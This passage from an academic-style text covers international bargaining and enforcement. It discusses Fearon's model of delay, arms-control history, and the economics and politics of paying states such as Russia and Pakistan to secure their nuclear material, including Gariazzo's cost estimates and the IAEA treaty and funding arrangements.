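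Waiting also destroys much of the value the governments are bargaining over. If neither concedes at the start, each can expect no more than it would have received by conceding on the first day. When *r* is 0.10, that is 3 each, or 6 together, whereas an immediate agreement would have been worth 10. When *r* is 0.05, they expect 12 together out of a possible 20. The loss is 40 per cent in both cases because the more patient governments wait twice as long but discount the future at half the rate. The material stays badly guarded during that longer wait, and people whom a stolen bomb might kill have reason to weigh the extra years differently from the governments.

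The model also has equilibria in which one side concedes at once, or is likely to, so patient pairs need not reach a stalemate. Delay is also shorter when the loss from failure is large compared with the difference between the deals. In Fearon's example, where winning is 20 per cent better than losing and *r* is 0.10, the parties agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time even in the least efficient equilibrium.

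Agreement also comes sooner if the gains will be short-lived. Central banks that want to steady a currency this month have little reason to bargain for long, whereas a government negotiating the rules of a lasting regime may live with the result for decades. Fearon concluded that states may find it harder to create a regime the more durable they expect it to be.

When many states negotiate, they can partly counter a government that holds out by threatening to go ahead without it. France and Germany made such a threat when talks with Britain over the Single European Act, the European Community's 1986 treaty reform, stalled. The threat works less well against a state that the agreement needs, such as one with a large plutonium stock, because leaving it out would keep much of the danger in place.

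### Why cheating can look unimportant

If A and B expect any available deal to collapse, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They may refuse to talk, discuss better ways of monitoring, or sign something vague for political effect. Fearon pointed out that this creates a selection effect. Scholars of cooperation usually study serious negotiations, which take place where governments think they can control cheating. Bargaining will therefore look like the main obstacle in those cases, even if fear of cheating has prevented talks in many others.

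The case studies show this pattern. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little evidence that fear of reneging had hampered the 1978 Bonn economic summit. In world trade talks, the main difficulty was usually settling who would make the last concessions. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round made theirs in May 1967, just before the American delegation's authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. These cases are good evidence that disputes over terms can hold up an enforceable agreement. But we cannot conclude from them that such disputes are more common than enforcement problems, because the record leaves out talks that never began.

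Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, found a similar bias in research on compliance. Scholars they called the managerial school had observed that states generally obey their treaties even though violations are rarely punished. These scholars concluded that violations mostly come from vague wording, limited capacity or unexpected changes, and that states should respond with advice and technical help instead of sanctions.

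Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning with that of a school board member who attends concerts to learn whether orchestras need rehearsals. She hears few mistakes from an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals by three quarters, and decides that rehearsing makes no difference. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments that cannot enforce demanding treaties may sign undemanding ones and comply with them easily.

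The orchestra's choice of music corresponds to what Downs and colleagues called the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from complying. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

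Downs and colleagues' evidence from arms control broadly fits their argument. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and SALT II would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The later START treaty, however, cut warheads by about 40 per cent without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet system had changed so much that the old rivalry was no longer a fair baseline. That is plausible, but it removes one of the best counterexamples from the test.

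Trade gives firmer support to the view that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement, because the same institution came to demand more of its members over time. Under the old trade rules, a government could veto a ruling against itself, and members had used authorised sanctions only once. When the Uruguay Round deepened their commitments, governments also made rulings and retaliation nearly automatic. They would be unlikely to have fought for these powers if enforcement hardly mattered.

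Taken together, the two arguments make good compliance much weaker evidence about whether enforcement problems limit cooperation. Parties may drop whatever they cannot enforce before they start bargaining over the rest, then spend years negotiating a treaty that everyone obeys. Fearon suggested a way to check whether fear of cheating has kept cooperation shallow. If it has, leaders should know that they are missing large gains and should be looking for better ways to monitor and enforce agreements. He also recommended studying a whole issue area over time, including years without serious talks, as he did for arms control in the 1950s and 1960s.

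### Arms control in the early Cold War

The field's first great failure began in June 1946, when the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all nuclear work that could lead to weapons. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, and the talks failed.

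On a bargaining interpretation, the Baruch Plan failed because the American and Soviet governments disagreed about the rules and the order of the steps, and neither needed a quick agreement. The United States had the only bombs, while the Soviet Union was building its own and tested one in 1949. But mistrust explains much of the same behaviour. The American sequence would have had Soviet leaders admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs, and the Soviet sequence would have had Americans disarm before they could check whether anyone else was building a weapon. With perfect enforcement, the sequence would have mattered much less, although the governments could still have disagreed about international control of their nuclear industries. The plan's failure therefore does not clearly favour either explanation.

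In the 1950s the Soviet government continued to reject inspections on its territory. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations replied that disarmament without inspections would be unenforceable and dangerous. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors would no more ignore secrets than a mouse would ignore cheese. His objection was also about commitment, since he did not trust the United States to keep its promise not to use inspections for spying.

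The United States and the Soviet Union held serious talks when each could check the other's compliance from outside its territory. After six years of argument over a complete ban on nuclear tests, including how many inspections it would involve, the governments settled in 1963 for a ban that excluded underground tests. Each could easily detect a breach of this ban and respond in kind. Reconnaissance satellites later allowed each side to detect breaches of the limits in SALT I. By then the main disputes were over which missiles to count and over the number and placement of missile defences. This sequence fits Fearon's selection effect, which implies that bargaining becomes the visible obstacle once monitoring is possible.

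The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that most American officials in the 1950s doubted that arms agreements could be verified, but also believed that an arms build-up would serve the country better than even a verifiable agreement. He concluded that they had Deadlock preferences. Fearon agreed that this could describe particular negotiations, but thought that Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the wider Cold War as a war of attrition. In June 1955 Dulles wrote that "the Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and he advised against giving up this advantage for little in return.

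Dulles's memo is strong evidence for his own reasoning, because he accepted that the arms race was expensive and expected a better settlement by waiting. It is weaker evidence about the American government as a whole. In Evangelista's account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not regard the race as costly, so Deadlock may be the right description of their position. The history supports the claim that quarrels over terms can block an enforceable agreement. It includes no comparison between more and less patient governments, so it does not show that a longer shadow of the future makes these quarrels worse.

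Fearon could offer only rough comparisons as evidence for this. Border disputes, whose settlements should last indefinitely, often drag on for decades, like the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands. Governments agree much faster on short-lived measures such as a joint currency intervention. These cases differ in many other ways, though, and he acknowledged that a leader's discount rate is hard to measure.

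### Could they split the difference?

It seems strange for A and B to fight a war of attrition over something they can divide. They could adopt a deal that gives each 0.5 a year, or choose deal *x* and have A pay B 0.2 a year. With *r* at 0.10, either arrangement would be worth 5 to each side at once, compared with the 3 it can expect from holding out. In the standard bargaining model, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two parties who know each other's payoffs take turns making offers of any size, and they agree immediately, however patient they are.

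Fearon gave two reasons why delay might persist. Leaders may find it hard to make new offers, since each one has to satisfy ministries and interest groups at home. More importantly, governments do not know how much a failure to agree would hurt the other side, and claims alone are not convincing because each side has a reason to bluff. Holding out is more persuasive because a government that would be badly hurt by failure cannot hold out as long.

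He worked this out for a version of the model with two possible deals. The state that gets its preferred deal receives 1 a year, and the other receives 0. Until they agree, each state loses between 1 and 2 a year, and it knows its own loss but not its rival's. With a discount rate *r* of 0.10, a state that loses 1.5 a year holds out for about 4 years, and one that loses 1.25 holds out for about 9. If those two meet, the first gives in after about 4 years. At a discount rate of 0.05, all these times double, because delay matters less and a state has to hold out longer to show that its annual loss is just as low.

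Side payments do not remove the difficulty, because the parties still have to agree on the size of the payment, and each has the same reason to exaggerate. When governments can make any offer they like, models with private information give different predictions about delay. In some, governments settle almost at once if waiting does them little harm, notably when only one side makes offers and only the other has private information. In others, delay grows without limit as the governments become more patient. Long delay between patient governments is therefore possible, but it is not a general result of bargaining theory.

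Private information can also prevent governments from finding the best agreement. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, studied states that each have only partial information about which common policy would serve them best. Both would gain from sharing what they know, but if they also want different policies, each has a reason to report whatever favours its own. Letting one state lead settles the choice, but the follower then withholds information that the leader could use against it. Morrow concluded that an arrangement can solve the distribution problem or the information problem, but not both.

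Delegating the decision to an international organisation only partly resolves distributive conflict. In the formal model of *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states misrepresent their preferences so that the common policy will suit them. Delegation improves their coordination but leads them to waste more on costly signals. They delegate only if their interests are fairly close and they are not very uncertain about each other. Governments with a severe distributive conflict are therefore the least likely to delegate.

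### When bargaining power is about to shift

Private information is a weaker explanation for disputes that last decades. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, noted that a quarter of civil wars last at least ten years and a tenth last more than twenty-five. After a few years of fighting, each side should have a good idea of the other's strength. He thought private information might explain why such conflicts begin, but that long ones more often come from an inability to make binding promises. He called this a research "bet". The argument also applies imperfectly to treaty talks, because governments that are only waiting may learn less about each other than armies do when they fight.

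These promises concern the use of future bargaining power. Suppose B is strong today and A will be strong tomorrow. A would like to avoid a fight by promising B generous terms for years to come, but once A is stronger it will want to renegotiate. B may therefore prefer to fight while it is still stronger. In Powell's model, this happens if the coming shift in power is larger than the total gain from avoiding a fight, even if neither side is mistaken or hiding information.

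Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested a mechanism of this kind in the laboratory, using a model from Fearon (1995). In each round, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth 1. If player B refused, each lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for all remaining rounds. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round on. After every round, the game had a 30 per cent chance of continuing in one group and a 70 per cent chance in the other, and both players knew the chance for their group.

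If the chance of another round is 0.7, B should refuse any first offer, even the entire resource, because taking everything in round one and then facing a stronger A is worth about 1.6 to B, while the lottery is worth about 2.1. If the chance is 0.3, later rounds matter less, and B should accept an offer of 0.73. A higher chance of another round should therefore produce more conflict.

Tingley assigned 36 students to each condition and paid them according to their results. Each student played everyone else in the session once, then played them all again. The first time through, the groups refused first offers about equally often, 54 per cent with the long shadow and 55 per cent with the short one. The second time, the figures were 63 and 51 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual level. The gap was much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more. The first time through,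 participants refused 43 per cent of these with the long shadow and 24 per cent with the short one. The second time, they refused 61 and 35 per cent.

The difference is in the direction the theory implies, but behaviour was far from its prediction of all refusals in one group and none in the other. Tingley thought participants were still learning the game, which would explain why the gap widened in the second set. The experiment also did not test Fearon's formula for delay, because nobody in it held out for the better of two deals and the harm came from a shift in strength that his 1998 model does not contain. It does show that people who expect to meet again can be more willing to accept the losses from a fight now, which the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma alone would not suggest.

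## Paying another state to guard its nuclear material

In the guarding examples so far, spending by either state made both safer by the same amount. Real stocks of nuclear material differ more in how well they are secured. A government with excellent vaults may have more to fear from a neighbour's badly locked warehouse than from its own material, and more guards at home will not secure that warehouse. It can offer to pay the neighbour for better guarding, but the two must then agree on a price and on who checks the work.

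### Whose effort counts

Each side's bargaining strength depends partly on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the main ways they can in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), and Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett later applied them to problems between states. Suppose three states make efforts of 5, 3 and 1. If the good is slower climate change, its level depends on the total, 9, and a unit of effort helps equally whichever state makes it. If the good is deflecting an asteroid, only the best single effort counts, so the level is 5. If it is a weakest-link good, the smallest effort sets the level, which is 1. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant maintains a stretch of sea wall, and the flood comes in over the lowest stretch.

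When a good depends on the sum of all contributions, a small state that holds out reduces the total only slightly, so it has little bargaining power, although it can easily free-ride. If only one state can deflect an asteroid, it will probably do so for its own sake, and the others can offer it little beyond money. With a weakest-link good, the state that does least sets the level for everyone, however much the others spend, so it can ask for a lot in return for doing more.

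Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), explained why large states often pay more than their share. In 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger fraction of national income on defence. A large ally has more at stake in the common defence, so it keeps spending after a small ally, already protected by the large one's forces, has stopped. The United States could make up for a small ally's low military spending by spending more on its own forces, but it cannot make up for weak security at a foreign nuclear vault this way, because the guards have to stand on another government's territory.

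Protection against nuclear theft is close to a weakest-link good because thieves can choose where to strike. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, pointed out that the material for a bomb would fit in a suitcase and that border officials cannot easily detect it. Once it leaves the building, it could be anywhere. He argued that most of the global risk comes from a few sites where unusually weak security faces unusually capable thieves.

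The least guarded site is not always the most dangerous. Security that would be ample in Canada might be far too weak in Pakistan, where large armed groups might attack and insiders might help them. The danger also depends on how much material a site holds. In 2009 about 130 research reactors still ran on highly enriched uranium, many with minimal security, but many of those did not hold enough for a bomb. Russia had the largest stocks, in the largest number of buildings.

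Effort at the more secure sites also reduces the overall risk, whereas it would be wasted if security were a pure weakest-link good. Suppose three sites have independent yearly chances of theft of 5, 1 and 1 per cent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 6.9 per cent. Halving the risk at the worst site lowers this to 4.4 per cent, while halving it at one of the others lowers it to 6.4 per cent. Improving the worst site helps most, but some thieves may then turn to the next-weakest one.

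A state therefore gains leverage from poor guarding only if it holds enough material to matter and worries about theft less than the states that might pay. Many governments do seem to worry less. In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn (2012) blamed weak security mainly on complacency, the belief that nuclear terrorism is not a serious threat and that existing measures are good enough.

His American examples show the same gap between private and shared losses within a single country. In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission set no security rules for companies that held weapons-usable material, assuming they would protect something so valuable. Critics replied that the theft of enough material for a bomb would harm society far more than it would cost the owner. A private plutonium plant at West Valley, New York, had one guard by day and none at night. Washington could eventually order American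 companies to improve their security, but it cannot order a foreign government to do so.

### What the host can charge

Suppose better guarding costs the host state 5 and is worth 2 to the host and 9 to another state. The host will not pay for it alone, because it would lose 3. Any payment from the other state between 3 and 9 leaves both better off, but they may disagree over how to divide the total gain of 6. The Nash bargaining solution is a payment of 6, which gives each state a gain of 3.

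The payer's main fallback is to protect itself at its own borders. If searching cargo would give it a net benefit of 3, and good guarding abroad would make the searches unnecessary, it will pay the host no more than 6. The amount in dispute shrinks to 3, the range between payments of 3 and 6, and an equal split now means a payment of 4.5.

The host does better if it seems not to care about guarding its material. A government that values guarding at 6 will pay the cost of 5 itself and end with 1. If it can convince the payer that it values guarding at only 2, it may collect a payment of 6 and end with 7. The payer, in turn, has a reason to exaggerate the danger to the host. But if the host is complacent rather than bluffing, good evidence might raise the value it puts on guarding above 5, and then nobody needs to pay it. Bunn thought that persuading leaders of the danger was the key to better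 security.

Payment can also create moral hazard, in which help with a problem weakens the reason to avoid it. If donors pay only where security is bad, a government that repairs its fences early gives up money it might have received by letting them rust.

After signing a deal, the host is still tempted to cheat. If it receives a payment of 6 and guards the material properly, it nets 3, but if it doesn't guard the material, it keeps all 6. Suppose the payment recurs every year and the payer stops permanently after the first year the host cheats. The host will then keep its word if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If the payment is only 4, it must value next year's payoff at least three quarters as much. As in Fearon's model, the side with the worse terms is harder to hold to them, so a donor that drives the price down may have to spend more on inspection.

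A donor that pays for cameras, fences and detectors can check that they exist more easily than it can judge whether the guards are diligent, so it may not get the protection it wanted. Bunn described how the security chief at Seversk, a huge Russian plutonium and uranium plant, complained that guards patrolled without ammunition and that corruption among them was widespread. Insiders carried out all but one of the documented thefts of bomb material, and an insider helped with the other.

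### American money and Russian sites

The largest effort to pay for another state's nuclear security began as the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1991 the US Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the Defense Department helped secure and dismantle weapons. The Energy Department ran a second programme, Material Protection, Control and Accounting, for uranium and plutonium outside weapons. According to Gariazzo (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Mutual Benefits in Bilateral Nuclear Security Regimes*, money for Russian nuclear security became available only in fiscal year 1993, and by 1995 the Defense Department's programme had a budget of $401 million.

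The United States spent billions of dollars on Russian nuclear security. Bunn wrote that in the 1990s some sites had gaping holes in their fences and no detector to catch someone carrying out plutonium in a briefcase. By 2009 the two countries had fixed most of these weaknesses, although corruption and insider theft remained serious threats. This is good evidence that paying for another state's security can work, even between recent enemies.

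The United States also bought material outright. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel and sold it to American power companies. By the last shipment in 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion. This arrangement carries less moral hazard than aid for guarding, because Russia earned money by getting rid of dangerous material rather than by having it poorly protected. The deal still led to distributive conflict. For several years the American buyer paid on delivery for the enrichment work but not for the natural uranium in the fuel, and Russia held back shipments until the two sides settled the dispute in 1999.

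The United States and Russia also disagreed over the terms of liability. American contractors wanted protection from lawsuits if something went wrong at a Russian site, and the 1992 agreement governing the Defense Department's work gave them almost complete immunity. Russian officials later objected that immunity should not extend to deliberate damage. Even perfect enforcement would not have settled who should bear the risk of an accident. The disagreement delayed a joint plan to dispose of surplus plutonium until the governments compromised in 2006.

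The 1992 agreement exempted the aid from Russian taxes and duties. When Russian officials tried to charge them anyway, the problem was defection, or at least a government that could not make its own tax offices keep its promise. There was also a distributive side, since any tax on the aid moves money from guarding nuclear material to the Russian treasury.

American officials wanted to check that Russian sites had installed the equipment, but Russian officials did not want foreigners inside weapons facilities. Bunn noted that even in 2009, Russian law forbade experts to give the Americans detailed assessments of the remaining weaknesses. At some closed sites, American officials accepted photographs or video of the installed equipment instead of a visit. Where Russia supplied such proof, secrecy explains its refusals to allow visits better than a plan to take the money without doing the work.

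Kraska (2005), in *Averting Nuclear Terrorism*, thought instead that most obstacles to threat reduction around the world were bureaucratic and inertial, and that only a few came from basic strategic disagreement. He cited funding shortfalls, infighting between agencies and a lack of political will. His view fits the slow start in Russia, and it is a useful warning against treating every late shipment as a bargaining strategy. It is less convincing about liability, where each side had a clear interest in making the other bear the risk. A dispute that officials call bureaucratic may also be a fight between governments over terms.

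The 1992 agreement expired in 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. According to Gariazzo's chronology, the joint material-protection programme ended the same year. The two countries suspended nuclear-security work after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the wider threat-reduction programme ended on 1 January 2015. By then Russia was much richer than in the 1990s, and its officials said it would pay for security itself. A host that values guarding at more than it costs does not need a donor, so guarding can continue after the payments end. But American experts could no longer see how well Russia was guarding its material, and the timing suggests that cooperation ended at least as much because of political hostility as because of money.

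### Gariazzo's estimates

Gariazzo, then a doctoral student in nuclear engineering at Texas A&M University, tried to calculate what such cooperation was worth. His model has a host state, which spends *g* a year on guarding its material, and a target state, which spends *b* a year on catching stolen material at its borders. Each state tries to minimize the sum of its spending and its expected losses from an attack.

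The host loses material at a rate of αe^(−λ*g*) a year. Here α is the loss rate if the host spends nothing extra, and λ measures how quickly spending reduces it. The unit is the "significant quantity" that international inspectors use as a rough measure of a bomb's worth, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The two total costs are

host: *g* + *PK*ₕαe^(−λ*g*)

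target: *b* + *K*ₜe^(−µ*b*)[αe^(−λ*g*) + Γ]

*P* is the chance that lost material leads to a successful attack on the host, and *K*ₕ and *K*ₜ are the losses the host and the target would each suffer if attacked. e^(−µ*b*) is the chance that material gets past the target's border controls, and µ measures how well border spending works. Γ accounts for material from other countries.

Acting alone, the host raises its spending until the last dollar reduces its own expected loss by one dollar. It ignores the target's loss, just as A ignored B's safety in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The target then chooses its best level of border spending given what the host has spent. In the cooperative version, the states choose *g* and *b* to minimize their combined cost, and they bargain over how to divide the saving.

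Gariazzo applied the model with the United States as the target and, as the host, the Soviet Union in 1985, Russia in 1995, 2008 and 2015, and Pakistan in 2008. The 1985 figures below are his results, and the 1995 figures are calculated from his inputs and formulas. All are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Soviet Union, 1985 | Russia, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Host's guarding, acting alone | 0 | 304 |
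| American border spending, acting alone | 0 | 163 |
| Host's total cost, acting alone | 2 | 375 |
| American total cost, acting alone | 397 | 375 |
| Host's guarding under cooperation | 35 | 446 |
| American border spending under cooperation | 0 | 0 |
| Joint saving | 354 | 233 |
| Payments that leave both better off | 34 to 388 | 81 to 314 |

In both cases the cheapest joint plan spends all the money on the host's vaults and none on American borders. A dollar prevents more harm at the source because λ is larger than µ, by a factor of about 66 in 1985 and three in 1995. But the plan leaves the host worse off unless the United States pays it. In 1995 the plan would have raised Russia's total cost by 81 and lowered the American cost by 314. As in the payment example, the two states would have had to agree on how to divide the net gain, here 233.

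The other three cases include factors that the cost formulas leave out. In the 2008 case, Gariazzo described a partnership that continued even though interest in it had waned because Russia's economy had strengthened, other terrorist threats had appeared and some American legislators were tired of paying. In the 2015 case, he still found possible gains from cooperation, but domestic and foreign politics kept the two governments from pursuing them. By then he also counted North Korea and Pakistan as possible sources of a stolen weapon. With more possible sources, the United States has more reason to spend on its own borders, where it can stop material from anywhere, and should pay any one host less. In the Pakistan case, he found that cooperation benefited both sides at least somewhat. He also ran variants of that case, including one in which terrorists set off a weapon where it was stored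 instead of in a city.

### When insecurity earns money

In Gariazzo's analysis of the 1985 case, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have gained $177 million if they had split the saving equally. The Soviet Union's total cost without a deal was less than $2 million, so its half of the saving would have left it with a profit of about $175 million. The United States would have paid it about $211 million for $35 million worth of guarding. *Nuclear Insecurity as a Commodity* (2017), his conference paper on the same project, describes insecurity as a bargaining chip that a state can use to raise its payoff.

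An equal split is only one way to divide the saving. If the United States had paid just the cost of the extra guarding, its own cost would have fallen from $397 million to $44.5 million, and the Soviet Union would have had almost no cost. Both would have been better off, and neither would have profited much from bad security. At the other extreme, the Soviet Union could have taken the whole saving and left the United States no better off than before.

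The host profits when it has little to lose itself. In the 1995 case, Russia faced a total cost of $375 million without a deal, so it would still have had a net cost even if it had captured the entire saving of $233 million. The danger that insecurity becomes a business is therefore greatest when the host spends little on security and sees little threat to itself. Such a host is also the most likely to need paying.

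The model compares one year's costs at fixed levels of danger, and the host cannot choose to become more dangerous before the talks, so it does not show that a government would weaken its security on purpose. Evidence from Russia is mixed. The general in charge of guarding Russian warheads said his budget was only half of what the United States was giving for warhead security. American money may have let Moscow spend less of its own, but a government in economic collapse might have had nothing more to spend. The large improvements by 2009 count against the idea that Russia kept its sites weak to get paid.

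The dollar figures are uncertain. Gariazzo called his results "evocative, not definitive" and warned that the numbers were good to two significant digits at best. For 1985 he had no record of any Soviet loss, so he estimated α with a rule for events that have not yet been observed, applied to a 36-year period. To estimate how well Soviet spending worked, he used American sources, a 1955 report on acceptable accident rates for American weapons and a 1957 figure for what the United States spent on accounting for material. The American border figure came from a plan to put radiation monitors at 22 crossings, which the government never carried out.

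The data for the 1990s are better but still thin. The loss rates, 0.249 of a bomb's worth for 1994 and 0.0149 for 1995, are based on material that police seized. Seizures are a poor guide to thefts. Bunn observed that in virtually all the known cases, nobody had noticed the material was missing until it was seized, so other thefts may have escaped notice. A low number of seizures in a year could reflect either good guarding or bad police work. For Russian spending in 1995, Gariazzo used $200 million, which is a regulator's pledge of $1 billion spread over five years.

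He also valued a life at about $47,000 in Moscow and $3.9 million in New York, based on separate studies of each country. This widens the gap between what an attack would cost the two states, and so raises the amount the United States should be willing to pay. These values make sense for predicting what governments will do, but they are a poor measure of what guarding is worth to the people it protects.

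A difference between the two formulas affects the results more than any of these inputs. The host's expected loss includes *P*, the chance that lost material leads to a successful attack, which Gariazzo set at 3 per cent for 1985. The American formula omits this term, so it counts any bomb's worth of material that gets past the border as a bomb that explodes in Manhattan. If the same 3 per cent applied to New York, the American expected loss without cooperation would fall from $397 million to $12 million, and the joint saving from $354 million to less than $1 million.

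The 1995 result holds up better under the same correction. Gariazzo put *P* at 60 per cent for that year, so the saving falls only from $233 million to about $154 million. But he based the 60 per cent on the fatal terrorist attacks of any kind that Moscow suffered in six of the ten years from 1991 to 2000. Most terrorists who can plant a bomb could not build a nuclear weapon, so the true figure must be far lower.

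The model's structure is still useful because it shows why a target state might pay for foreign vaults instead of its own border posts, and why the payment can exceed the cost of the work. The model cannot explain why cooperation failed, because it includes only costs in dollars. It implies that the governments passed up gains in 1985 and 2015, and Gariazzo had to explain this by Cold War hostility and domestic politics, which are outside the model. It also omits the risk of letting a rival see inside a weapons site.

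### Secrets that money does not cover

The loss of secrecy can be so large that no payment would suit both states. In the payment example, suppose the work would also expose secrets that the host values at 7. The host would then need a payment of at least 10, but the other state will pay no more than 9, so the distributive conflict becomes a Deadlock. If a less intrusive form of help cut the loss of secrecy to 4, a payment between 7 and 9 would again suit both.

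Pakistan comes close to this situation. Its government feared that the United States might be tempted to seize its nuclear weapons. Bunn reported in 2009 that Pakistan therefore did not let American experts visit the sites or learn where they were. Pakistani officials also suspected that American equipment might contain listening devices. The two countries settled for advice on how to find and fix weaknesses, and help in buying and installing equipment. More money would not have removed the fear, because knowledge of the sites would help the United States seize the weapons however much it had paid.

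Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examined American decisions about helping other nuclear powers, including rivals, make their arsenals safer. It offered a general explanation based on how difficult the technology is to share. A government can share a simple safety device by describing the idea, but sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, because much of the know-how is not written down. In the process, they may reveal how their weapons work.

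Electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a weapon without a code illustrate the difference. The early locks were simple enough that American officials could tell the Soviet Union about the principle in the 1960s without giving away a weapon design. Later locks were built into the warhead. When American officials considered sharing them with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001, they had to weigh the safety of those countries' weapons against the secrets that the help might reveal. They decided not to share the locks with either country.

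Ding's account, unlike a quarrel over price, explains why states that cannot cooperate on warheads may still cooperate on fences, training and regulations. It also suggests that a donor facing this obstacle should offer help that reveals less, rather than offer more money. Russia is harder for the account to explain. American and Russian laboratories worked together for years on complex systems for tracking material, and the contacts they built up may have made this possible, as Ding's argument implies. But the fights over liability and taxes had little to do with the technology's complexity.

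Complexity is also a weak explanation for why cooperation stops. The systems that Americans and Russians had shared for two decades did not become harder to share in 2014. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear-security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, reported that strategic competition had since derailed official engagement. The centre still existed, and in July 2026 it hosted two days of talks between Chinese and American experts.

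## Worldwide rules on nuclear-material protection

Two governments can agree between themselves that one will pay the other to guard the nuclear material it holds, but worldwide rules also need the consent of governments that hold none. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in 22 countries, some in weapons programmes and some in civilian use. The other 170 or so governments would also suffer if terrorists stole enough for a bomb, but they have little or nothing to guard, and many have asked for something in return for supporting the rules.

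### What governments have signed

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which governments adopted in 1979 and amended in 2005. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member and makes no exception for military stocks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that governments do not divert material to weapons, publishes more detailed guidance. Most of the figures below come from the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025). The count of parties to the Amendment also includes Mongolia, which ratified it in April 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

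| Arrangement | What it requires | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Convention (in force 1987) | Guard civilian material in international transport; make theft a crime | 165 parties |
| Amendment (in force 2016) | Guard civilian material and plants at home; make sabotage a crime | 138 parties |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Account for and secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons materials | All UN members |
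| IAEA guidance | Nothing binding; expert reviews by invitation | 108 review missions, 1995 to 2024 |
| Nuclear Security Fund (2002) | Nothing; gifts are voluntary | 38 donors in 2024, including 21 states |
| Summits (2010 to 2016) | Whatever each leader chose to pledge | About 50 invited governments |

None of these arrangements sets a minimum number of guards. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" measures, and parties to the Amendment must apply its principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Each government decides what those words mean at its own sites, so it can comply without guarding its material well. The Convention also lets parties withhold information that would endanger their security or the protection of their material (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

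At the four summits, leaders brought their own pledges, and groups of governments signed joint commitments that others were free to decline, so no single government could hold up the rest. Roth (2024), in *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*, credited the summits with hundreds of national and joint actions. In 2014, for example, 35 governments promised to follow the IAEA's recommendations and accept regular reviews. But nothing obliged the signatories to continue once leaders stopped meeting, and Roth wrote that this pledge and many others had since faded.

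The number of parties to the amended Convention more than tripled during the summit years, according to The Foreign Service Journal. Most of the earlier delay was probably because governments treated ratification as a low priority. The United States pressed other governments to ratify, yet its own Congress took until 2015 to pass the necessary laws. As of mid-2025, 27 parties to the Convention had not joined the Amendment. Many of them have no weapons-usable material, so for them the treaty means legislative work with little visible benefit.

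### Who pays

The IAEA pays for nuclear security from its regular budget, which comes from dues that every member owes, and from the Nuclear Security Fund, which takes voluntary contributions. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, said in its *Statement of the Group of 77 and China during the Informal Consultations* (2025) that nuclear security should be "funded only by extrabudgetary voluntary resources".

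The main donors want a broader funding base. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), the European Union said that the work depended on reliable money from both the Fund and the regular budget. The EU had given nearly €67 million since 2003, and it called on other donors to give more. Even perfect enforcement of dues would not end this disagreement, because members would still have to decide whether those dues should cover nuclear security.

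From 2019 to 2024, the IAEA set aside between €20 million and €94 million a year from the Fund, including €28 million in 2024. If members had raised that €28 million through dues, the poorest would have owed about €280 each, because the UN scale on which the IAEA bases its dues has a floor of 0.001 per cent. China would have owed roughly €4 million. The cost to their own treasuries therefore cannot be the main objection for most of the bloc.

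The bloc's statement suggests a better explanation. In it, the bloc asked for a balance between security work and what diplomats call promotional work, such as help with nuclear power, medicine and farming. If members will not raise the total budget, more money for security may mean less for the help that many developing countries joined the IAEA to get. The bloc also insisted that member states, not IAEA staff, should set the priorities.

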